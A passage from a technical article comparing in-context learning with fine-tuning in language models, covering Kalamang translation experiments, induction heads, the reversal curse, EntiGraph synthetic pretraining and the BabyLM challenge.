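Gemini 1.5 Pro could fit the whole book in its prompt and scored slightly higher than Tanzer. The 2-point difference means little, since Shaw and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 3 for their own GPT-4.1 scores. Tanzer wasn't a fluent speaker, so matching him falls far short of mastering Kalamang. But the rise from 17 to nearly 60 is far too large to be noise, and it came from a tiny amount of material by the standards of pretraining.

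### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains explanations of how the language works and example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that partly accounts for word order.

| Prompt | Length in words and punctuation marks | Into Kalamang | Into English |
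|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the improvement in translation into Kalamang and all of the improvement in translation into English. A word list alone did better than the explanations in both directions, though it was about a ninth as long.

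The whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than its examples alone for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations quote Kalamang words that the examples don't include. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't rule out that the book's grammar explanations also helped. The gap also shrank to 0.7 points when they formatted the examples with glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role. Glosses also contain grammar, in a much more compact form, so the result is evidence against the usefulness of long prose explanations more than against the usefulness of grammar itself.

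Other experiments had similar results. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that excerpts from grammar books hardly improved translation from Manchu. Shaw and colleagues cite a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with only the dictionary and sentence pairs from a book than with the whole book. For Guarani, which Gemini probably saw a little of in pretraining, Aycock and colleagues found that adding the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

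Aycock and colleagues also criticise the test. Its sentences are short and easy, there are only 50 in each direction, and Tanzer could have learned from some of them while translating others. Visser's book describes Kalamang for linguists and isn't meant to teach anyone to speak it.

Shaw and colleagues tried a harder test with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little presence online. They wrote new sentences that people might need and had native speakers translate them. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 chrF with a 373-page grammar and a dictionary, and 19.2 with the dictionary and the grammar's 2,001 sentence pairs. A linguist who knew no Kanuri and had the same material scored 19.3, so part of the problem is the grammar book itself. On a scale where 100% means judges can't tell a translation from a native speaker's, GPT-4.1's better translations scored 15% for fluency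 and 29% for accuracy. The high Kalamang scores therefore depend a good deal on the easy sentences.

### Translating from rules alone

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, dispute the claim that models can't use grammatical descriptions. They generated pairs of artificial languages, each defined by a list of rules that apply to both languages at once. One of their illustrations uses English and Japanese:

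$$\text{VP} \rightarrow \langle \text{VB NP},\ \text{NP VB} \rangle$$

This rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "open the box" becomes "hako wo akemasu". Other rules pair individual English and Japanese words. The prompt contained the rules and a sentence to translate, but no example translations. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so it could translate from rules. But its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language needs. It also fell noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. A different word order had almost no effect. Most mistakes involved vocabulary, such as choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated.

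These results conflict less with Aycock's than they appear to. Petty and colleagues gave the model a complete set of exact rules, including one for every word, whereas a reference grammar is incomplete and mostly prose. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The results show that models can apply explicit rules from a prompt, but not that they can work out Kalamang's rules from Visser's discussion and then apply them.

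### A lookup in two steps

The induction head is the best-understood way attention lets a model learn from its prompt. For example, a prompt might read "bal dog sor fish bal", with each word as one token. In Kalamang, "bal" means dog and "sor" means fish, so the next word should be "dog".

In an early layer, an attention head (one of many attention units that work in parallel) copies information from each token to the one after it. The stored values for "dog" then record that the previous token was "bal". In a later layer, the induction head compares the final "bal" with these records. It gives position $i$ the weight

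$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ measures how well the position matches. If "dog" has a score of 5 and the other four positions have 0, "dog" gets about 97% of the weight. The head copies the token at that position into its output, which raises the probability of "dog". If the prompt had paired "bal" with "cat", the same weights would have produced "cat".

This takes at least two attention steps, because the later head looks up information that the earlier one stored. Lee and colleagues cite a theoretical result that following a chain of $k$ such lookups takes at least about $\log k$ attention steps. This is one reason to expect deeper models to learn better from context.

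In Fittschen and colleagues' transplant experiment, described earlier, copying this circuit into a new model gave most of the advantage of earlier training on language, which suggests that the circuit matters. But an induction head mainly repeats what followed an earlier match, so it could help with a word list but can't by itself work out a verb ending that the prompt never shows. Other researchers have identified function vectors, which are internal representations of a task that a model extracts from examples and applies to a new input.

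### Inference over possible languages

A more general account treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. Suppose each text has a hidden property $c$, such as its language, its topic or the task it demonstrates. A perfect predictor would calculate

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, c)\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

It makes a prediction for each possible $c$, then weights the predictions by how probable the prompt makes each one.

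Suppose a model has learned from many languages that an unfamiliar one is equally likely to put its verbs last or in the middle. The prompt then includes a sentence that is nine times as likely in a verb-last language as in a verb-middle one. The probability of verb-last order rises from 50% to 90%, and a second such sentence raises it to almost 99%. Two examples are enough, without any change to the weights, because pretraining had already narrowed the likely word orders to two.

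Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed this account in 2021, and small models trained on synthetic texts with hidden topics behaved much as it predicts. There is also reason to expect it more generally, because the formula gives the lowest possible average loss if texts really are produced this way. The account explains how a model could learn Kalamang without having seen it, as long as the model had learned enough in pretraining about what languages tend to be like. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, a model trained only on artificial languages learned to predict natural ones from context, which is consistent with this.

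Real models can be poor at this kind of inference. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which the labels "negative" and "positive" for film reviews were replaced by "foo" and "bar". GPT-3 reached only about 60% accuracy after 32 examples, when guessing gives 50%. A learner that considered both possible meanings of "foo" plausible would need only an example or two. The Bayesian account can explain this result by assuming that GPT-3 gave such arbitrary labels a very low prior probability, but it predicts very little if the prior can be chosen afterwards to fit any result.

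### A step of gradient descent without changing the weights

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model should make, but not how a network computes them. One proposal is that attention can imitate training. Take a prompt with two examples, in which the input 1 gives 2 and the input 2 gives 4, followed by the input 3. Ordinary training could fit the rule $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. For a squared error of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

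$$w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, this is $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The prediction for any new input $x$ can also be written as

$$wx = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

A simplified attention layer does this. It compares the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier answers, weighted by how closely their inputs match the new one. It therefore gives the same prediction as a model trained for one step, although $w$ exists only implicitly and the network's weights don't change. Several layers can imitate several steps, as von Oswald and colleagues showed for linear regression in 2023.

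The mathematics shows that a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) can do this, and the regression experiments suggest that training can produce it. Neither shows that a large language model does the same when given a page of Kalamang. The match is also exact only if attention omits the exponential weighting used in the induction example and the inputs and answers are arranged in a convenient way. A large model probably uses several mechanisms, with simple lookup for words and something more abstract for word order.

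### A slow learner that produces a fast one

During pretraining, gradient descent changes the weights gradually over a very large number of documents. Within each document, the weights stay fixed, and the earlier tokens serve as a small training set for predicting the later ones. Weights that let the model use those earlier tokens well give a lower loss, so pretraining favours weights that make the model good at learning from context.

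On this view, pretraining is a slow outer loop that produces a fast inner learner, which works within a single prompt. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. A prompt with Visser's book, the word list and the sentence pairs has about 113,000 words and punctuation marks, while Kimi K2 was pretrained on more than 100 million times as many tokens. The pretraining tokens were used to build a general learner and the prompt uses that learner once, so the ratio doesn't mean that in-context learning is 100 million times as efficient as gradient descent.

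*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, asks why networks need so much pretraining data when they learn about as efficiently as people in narrower comparisons, such as learning a language from a book. It suggests that developers could avoid the problem by training far larger models on small, varied datasets with very high learning rates. The two-loop view offers a less radical answer, that the inner loop can learn efficiently even if the outer loop is very inefficient. That doesn't mean the outer loop has to be so inefficient, and the savings Kim and colleagues found suggest it doesn't. Pretraining also supplies facts and vocabulary, including all the English that a Kalamang translator needs, and nobody has measured how much of the data contributes to the ability to learn from context.

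In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to translate using reference material in the prompt. They used about 23,600 sentence pairs from 11 little-documented languages. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few example translations and, where available, passages from a grammar. They trained one copy of the model on the correct translations and another with GRPO, using the chrF score of its translation as the reward. Kalamang and four other test languages were not in the training data.

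| Training | Four Romansh varieties it trained on | Kalamang | Average of five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Supervised | 60.2 | 28.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 34.6 | 26.8 |

Supervised training worked better than reinforcement learning for the languages in the training data. Much of that improvement remained when the researchers removed the reference material from the prompt, because the model had stored those languages in its weights. But for most of the unfamiliar languages, the supervised model became worse than the original model at using the prompt. Reinforcement learning improved translation into all five unfamiliar languages, and this improvement depended on having the reference material in the prompt, as one would expect if training had improved the model's ability to learn from the prompt.

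The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the model trained with reinforcement learning could write out its reasoning before translating, while the supervised one trained directly on the finished translations. The researchers also repeated the reinforcement learning with parts of the prompt removed. The Kalamang score fell from 34.6 to 26.3 without the dictionary, to 27.3 without the example sentences, and only to 33.2 without the grammar passages. So even a model trained to use reference material got little from grammatical explanations.

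### More context, smaller gains

In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues also measured how the loss changes within a text. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the loss on a token falls as a power law in the number of tokens before it, and falls faster in larger models. Under a pure power law, every doubling of the context reduces the loss by the same percentage, whether from 100 tokens to 200 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

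The steeper curves are harder to explain than a uniformly lower loss, which a larger model could have because it knows more before it starts reading. That knowledge wouldn't make it learn faster as it reads. Lee and colleagues suspect that extra layers give the model more steps in which to combine information, though they say the effect isn't yet fully understood.

Long prompts also allow many-shot learning, in which a prompt contains hundreds or thousands of examples. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested prompts with up to a million tokens of material for translation involving Javanese and Sundanese. The gains levelled off quickly, and translations sometimes got worse near the maximum length. Some kinds of text in a single language helped about as much as sentence pairs, which is surprising because such text doesn't show how anything translates.

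Diminishing returns can come from the material or from the learner. A tenth example of a common word adds little for any learner. But in Aycock's experiment, the model translated into Kalamang better with prompts of about 800 words, containing examples chosen to match each sentence, than with the whole book. Many of those examples came from the book, so the model had not made full use of the information in it. Choosing the examples required a search through the full collection, so the short prompts reduced what the model read but not the data that someone had to collect.

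### Stopping to reread

The sleep experiments by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, show that more computation can help a model learn from the same context. Their models "sleep" after every window of 256 tokens by rereading it. Each extra pass revises the stored values that later tokens will use, and a learned gate controls how much of the old values to keep. In the extra passes, each token can also draw on later tokens in the window, which isn't possible on the first pass.

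The training loss covers only the predictions from the first pass. The extra passes can lower it only by making later windows easier to predict, so training optimizes them to do that.

The main test used models with 1.2 billion parameters, pretrained on 32 billion tokens and then adapted to longer contexts. To find unfamiliar code, the researchers collected 13 popular projects that had begun in 2025, after the training data was released. They varied the amount of earlier code and measured the loss on the final 256 tokens. Two passes reduced the context needed from about 16,000 tokens to roughly 7,600, the 2.10-fold saving given earlier, and four passes reduced it to roughly 6,700, the 2.39-fold saving. Going from two passes to four therefore saved only about another 12%.

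The sleeping models did slightly worse than the ordinary one in the first window, before any sleep. Their loss then dropped sharply after each sleep, and their advantage grew with context length. On simple word puzzles, such as reversing a word or removing a symbol, they kept improving as the prompt gave more examples, while the ordinary model often levelled off. The examples evidently still contained information that the ordinary model couldn't use.

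Training with sleep took two or four times as much computation, and the experiments didn't give the ordinary model extra computation to match. A larger ordinary model would also have learned faster from context, so it isn't clear that sleep is the best use of the extra computation. Its main attraction is that the trained model generates text almost as fast as the ordinary one. With a 128,000-token prompt, generation took only 2.6% longer with two passes and 7.6% longer with four, although the wait before the first token was about two or four times as long.

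### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

Translation is only one kind of learning from a prompt. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests other kinds with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen. Experts wrote the material, which includes the legal system of a fictional country, new programming languages and altered versions of real documents. A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the material, so the tasks depend on it.

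The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the material, and the average was 17.2%. These were leading models in late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The scoring is also strict, because an answer has to meet every requirement of a task, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, some of them about format. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A model could therefore have learned most of the material and still score 23.7%.

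Across the benchmark, more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring something in the material, and at least 60% involved misapplying it. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required, as well as the drone's number and destination.

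Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. They were better at applying rules that the material stated outright. In the Kalamang test, by contrast, examples helped more than explanations. The two tests require different skills, though, since a translator can copy words and phrases from similar sentences, while inferring a physical law requires comparing several measurements.

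Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether a system improves over a sequence of related tasks. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 0.189 with in-context learning alone, 0.148 with Mem0, a separate memory system, and 0.104 with a notepad. But Mem0 had the larger average gain, at 0.224 compared with 0.189.

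## The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The Kalamang tests measured how well models learn from material in a prompt, but not whether the same models would have learned more by training on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, then asked it the same questions.

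### Femp, glon and Daphne Barrington

Most of the facts use nonsense words, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. The simplest dataset has a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and each appears in ten training examples with different opening words. In the test, the model must choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another dataset has 69 deductions. The model should conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp, and it has six statements to choose from.

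A third dataset has 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The most elaborate dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents written like encyclopedia articles. The categories are related as they are in the real world but have made-up names, so dogs are called "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded animals "rony".

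The researchers generally fine-tuned the model for 200 to 1,000 steps on batches of 8 or 16 examples. For in-context learning, they put the whole dataset in the prompt unless it was one of the largest. For those, they used a random eighth of the documents, because many facts appeared more than once and the model did worse with very long prompts. In-context learning therefore sometimes had less data than fine-tuning.

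| Test | Fine-tuning | In context | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Worst | Better | Best |
| Simple deductions | Somewhat above chance | Much better | Best |
| Categories: reversals and deductions | Above chance | Moderately better | Often best |
| Categories: everything that follows from a single fact | Poor | Hardly better | Still poor |

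Summify's *Distinct Modes of Generalization from Parameters and Context*, an automatic summary of a Stanford talk on this work, gives different figures for reversals, 99% in context and 26% after fine-tuning. The celebrity test offers four names, so guessing would score 25%. By either set of figures, fine-tuning taught the model nothing useful about the reverse direction.

### Why "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A"

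Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" won't automatically be able to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", and it assigns the correct name no more probability than a random one.

Most of this follows from the next-token loss. When the model predicts "Valentina Tereshkova", the description hasn't appeared yet, so the update can't train the link from description to name that the reverse question needs. When it predicts "the first woman", the name has already appeared, so the update makes the description more likely after the name. More copies of the sentence should therefore strengthen only the link from name to description. To answer the reverse question, the model needs to train on a different sentence, in which the description comes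 before the name.

In a prompt, the whole sentence comes before the question, so attention can match the description in the question to the one in the sentence and retrieve the name, whether the sentence gives the name or the description first. According to Summify, models learn to use facts in the prompt this way partly because web pages contain many examples of reversed relations and logical inferences.

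The celebrity dataset also shows how a model can score below chance. The training sentences always put the name first for one group of celebrities but sometimes put the description first for a second group, so only the second group's names appeared as the answer to a description. When tested on the first group, the fine-tuned model chose names from the second.

Better training settings don't seem to help. *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* recounts how Berglund and colleagues tried a range of settings, model families and sizes. They also added facts about other people in both orders, hoping the model would learn the general pattern, but it didn't. The problem also occurs without fine-tuning. Summify describes models trained from scratch on 20,000 relationships that recalled them perfectly in the trained direction but scored 0% on held-out reversals.

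Fine-tuning does better when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. On the category dataset, it scored above chance on reversals even without added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also reach the answer through other facts. If the training data says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds through their wings. Real facts usually have many such connections, so the celebrity test probably exaggerates how often fine-tuned models fail on reversals in practice.

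In-context learning scored significantly lower on the reversals when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The model seems to find facts in a long prompt less reliably when the words are meaningless.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that the reversal failure is one case of a broader limit. In their view, training stores what helps with the current prediction but often misses what the same text implies for a different task. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in the 1920s in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but later went straight to the right places once they needed food or water. The researchers propose retrieving the relevant training text and putting it back in the prompt. This worked well in their experiments, although they used an ideal retrieval system that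 always found the right text.

### Adding the model's own inferences

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write out the reversed fact and be trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the local version, a model received one sentence at a time and wrote rephrasings and reversals. For instance, it should turn "Engineering is simpler than science" into "Science is more complex than engineering". In the global version, the model received the whole dataset along with one document from it, and wrote out everything that followed from combining that document with the rest. They then fine-tuned on both the original data and the new sentences.

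This brought fine-tuning up to the level of in-context learning on the celebrity test, and above it on several others. The added sentences all follow from facts the model already had, so they contain no outside information. The researchers only used more computation to make implied facts explicit.

The arrangement of the new sentences also mattered. If a document states a fact twice, the model can predict much of the second statement from the first, so the loss is low and the update is small. Splitting the documents into separate sentences prevents this. It consistently improved results when the training data included added inferences, but sometimes made fine-tuning worse when it didn't.

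The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which inferences to write down. Reversing every sentence is easy, but the number of possible combinations of facts grows very quickly. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids this problem because the model draws only the inference needed to answer the question.

### EntiGraph: 1.3 million tokens become 455 million

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied a similar idea to real documents. They wanted Llama 3 8B to answer questions from memory about 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training on the texts themselves made the model worse, even after they tuned the number of passes and mixed in ordinary pretraining text. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set harmed the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn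 it well.

Their method, EntiGraph, first has GPT-4 list the important people, places and ideas in an article. GPT-4 then takes two or three items from the list at a time and writes about how they are related in that article. An article with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a short text can yield a lot of new text. From the 265 articles, GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount, or about 1.7 million tokens for a 5,000-token article.

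Llama 3 8B was trained for two passes over this text, again mixed with ordinary pretraining data. The test had 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Model and material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages in its prompt | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph-trained model with retrieved passages | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 without the articles | 51.3% |
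| GPT-4 with the right article in its prompt | 86.1% |

Training on the EntiGraph text gave 80% of the improvement that the same model got from looking up passages. The trained model also scored higher than GPT-4 did without the articles, so GPT-4's existing knowledge of them can't explain the whole gain.

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Repeatedly paraphrasing the articles worked much less well, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was clearly rising more slowly than with EntiGraph.

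They explain the difference with a simple model of knowledge as links between items. An article might relate A to B in one place and B to C in another. Training on the article teaches those two links but not the one between A and C, which EntiGraph writes out. After $t$ synthetic texts, the share of links that the model knows is roughly

$$p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu_k(1-a_k)^t\right),$$

where $p$ is the share stated in the articles and $C$ is the share that further writing can add. The missing links fall into groups. A fraction $\mu_k$ of them have a chance $a_k$ of appearing in any one synthetic text. If a link has a 1% chance, 100 texts will include it with a probability of about 63%. A link with a 0.1% chance needs about 1,000 texts to reach the same probability. The easy links come first, so each further gain takes more text. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but it has enough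 adjustable constants to fit many smooth curves.

EntiGraph needs very little outside text but a lot of computation. Two training passes through 455 million tokens total 910 million, not counting the ordinary text or the computation used to generate the data. Rereading a 5,000-token article for each question would use that many tokens after about 180,000 questions, and training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading. Putting the articles in the prompt therefore takes less computation unless people ask a very large number of questions.

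### Thirty examples or a hundred and fifty

Models recall facts and draw inferences from them better when the facts are in the prompt than when they are trained into the weights, but many tasks require neither. In *Fine-tuned in-context learners for efficient adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems that were difficult for models in 2022.

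They also tried a combined method, in which each training sequence contains several solved examples followed by a new one, and the loss covers all the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on one question and answer at a time. At test time, the model fine-tuned with the combined method also gets solved examples in its prompt.

| Model size | Examples available | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
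| 2 billion | 30 | 27.3% | 37.2% | 55.3% |
| 2 billion | 150 | 50.7% | 37.6% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 52.8% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| 9 billion | 150 | 69.7% | 56.6% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion | 150 | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, prompting did better than fine-tuning on average. With 150 (only 46 to 87 on three of the tasks), fine-tuning did much better, because prompting had gained almost nothing from the extra examples. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at different points on different tasks, often between 10 and 100 examples. Combining the two nearly always matched or beat the better one, and Bornschein and colleagues estimate that it needed 3 to 10 times fewer examples for the same accuracy. Most of the benefit came from adding a single example to the prompt, and adding more than about five helped little.

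The largest gap was on a task with a simple rule that is hard for models to infer. The input is a string of 20 zeros and ones, and the model must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Prompted with 300 examples, the 27-billion-parameter model got fewer than 2% of the strings completely right. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and fine-tuning combined with prompting did so with about 30.

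Prompting also worked poorly when the answers contradicted those the model would normally give. One Big-Bench Hard task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, prompting did very badly, while the fine-tuned models learned the swap. Adding a short instruction that all the answers were reversed helped the fine-tuned models considerably. Most of the experiments used no instructions, so their results understate what a user could get from a carefully written prompt.

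On 11 simpler language tasks with at most 100 examples each, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% with fine-tuning, 82.1% with prompting and 85.1% with the two combined.

### A grammar that no model has seen

Big-Bench Hard is a public benchmark, so some of its problems may have been in the pretraining data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by inventing languages. Each language has a grammar that generates strings of symbols through layers of rules. In one language, the lowest layer includes a part that can become either "3 1" or "1 2 3".

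They gave 18 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language, either in the prompt or as training data. They measured how often a model's loss was lower on a correct string than on one with a single mistake. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This measure is fairer than comparing losses directly, because losses depend on the model and the prompt and can fall for incorrect strings too.

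After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 strings, the Qwen models averaged 0.78 and Llama 3 averaged 0.59. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning, and its lead grew as the number rose. Only a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did nearly as well in context as they did with fine-tuning.

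The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new language. Both methods then performed about equally, and they did well only when the new language was very close to the old one. Mosbach and colleagues, using 16 examples per method, had found in *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) that fine-tuning generalised better to different data. Ghosh and colleagues found the same on one of the natural-language datasets from that paper, but they suspect that its contents were in some models' training data.

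Using an invented grammar doesn't remove every effect of pretraining. In-context learning did worst when the strings used tokens the model had barely seen before, even though the rules were the same. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. The weaker in-context result resembles the drop Lampinen and colleagues found when they gave the celebrities nonsense names.

### Which method for which content

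A few examples in the prompt are usually enough to teach a model the format of a task it can already do. Fine-tuning can also teach the format, but it tends to need more examples and may damage an ability that was already good. Bornschein and colleagues found that fine-tuning slightly worsened translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, with or without examples in the prompt. For translation from English into those languages, combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt was only marginally better than prompting alone.

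Fine-tuning makes better use of the data than in-context learning when the task is to learn a statistical regularity from more than a few dozen examples. The parity task and the artificial grammars are the clearest cases. Similarly, when Lampinen and colleagues taught a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, in-context learning did better with very few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

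A model can use an isolated fact stated once in its prompt, but it typically needs many exposures, preferably in varied forms, to store the fact in its weights. Models also draw inferences from a fact better when it is in the prompt, unless the training data already spells the inference out. This advantage depends on how well the model uses its prompt. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some deductions with the facts in context than after ordinary fine-tuning.

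### Epochs and learning rates

Training settings alone can reverse a comparison between fine-tuning and prompting. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best number of passes through the data varied widely, with a median of 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3. They point out that in some earlier comparisons that favoured prompting, models were fine-tuned for only one to five passes.

Bornschein and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each task. When they instead used the same settings for every task, with 150 examples and the 9-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.2%, while the combined method's fell by only one percentage point. The best shared settings for fine-tuning alone used 15 passes, the most they tried, so more passes might have helped.

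With 30 examples, full fine-tuning reached 52.8% accuracy, prompting reached 57.1%, and fine-tuning with LoRA reached 59.1%. The LoRA runs also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), so LoRA may not account for all of the gain over full fine-tuning.

Choosing good settings normally takes extra labelled examples, which a count of training examples leaves out. Fine-tuning on 30 examples with settings chosen on 1,000 held-out examples uses 1,030 in total. Bornschein and colleagues avoided needing extra examples by testing the model on each new example before training on it.

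## BabyLM and the comparison with human learners

Language models usually compare poorly with people in sample efficiency. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a child can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many and still do worse than people on many tests.

### Ten million words or a hundred million

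BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on roughly the number of words a child hears. It began in 2023 and reached its fourth round in 2026. Models can train on up to 100 million words in the Strict track and up to 10 million in the Strict-Small track. A new Multilingual track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

Entrants may choose their own text, but the organisers also supply a 100-million-word set. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), it has about 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. The rest is mostly adult conversation.

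Entrants can train their models on this text more than once, but only up to a total of 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes. Before the organisers set this limit in 2025, entrants who used more computation tended to do better. The organisers think that hundreds of repetitions are nothing like what a child experiences, and that they favour teams with more computing power.

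BabyLM therefore limits both the outside text and the total number of words processed. Another language model may write or rewrite the training text. The words it produces count towards the limit, but the text it was trained on doesn't.

### The 2026 leaderboard

On 8 September 2026, the top model on the public Strict-Small leaderboard scored 42.25 overall. The organisers' simple baseline, which uses the old GPT-2 design, scored 37.38, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). The overall score averages nine measures. Seven test language ability, and two test whether a model resembles people. One of these two measures how well a word's improbability under the model explains how long people take to read it, and the other measures whether the model learns words in the same order as children. About a third of the top model's lead over the baseline came from these two measures.

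*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how an AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind the top model. It restated passages more compactly and used the words it saved for other text. It also changed what the model had to predict. Suppose a passage says someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, and the model must fill in a missing word further on. If the neighbouring words reveal the answer, the model doesn't practise using the earlier sentence. Qiushi Engine hid more of these nearby clues and trained the model on selected words, while keeping its predictions on ordinary text much the same. This raised the score from 42.02 to 42.25. The gain is small, but two runs from the same starting model both beat ordinary further training.

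In the Multilingual track, *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) beat the baseline by 11 points and ranked first at the time of submission. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also used a bigger model and a vocabulary of single characters. The result shows that concise text helps, but the large language model that wrote the text had already learned from far more than 100 million words.

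Changes to tokenisation helped less consistently. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn during training how to split words. This method raised the average score on six tests from 49.4 to 53.7 for one kind of network, but only from 50.6 to 50.8 for another.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many entrants in the 2025 round tried curriculum learning, which presents the text in a planned order, but that new training objectives and architectures worked best. One winning model, for example, was trained on the hidden words it predicted least accurately. In the Strict track, though, the best new entry had a language score of 58.4, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored up to 63.0. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones.

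### What 100 million words don't teach

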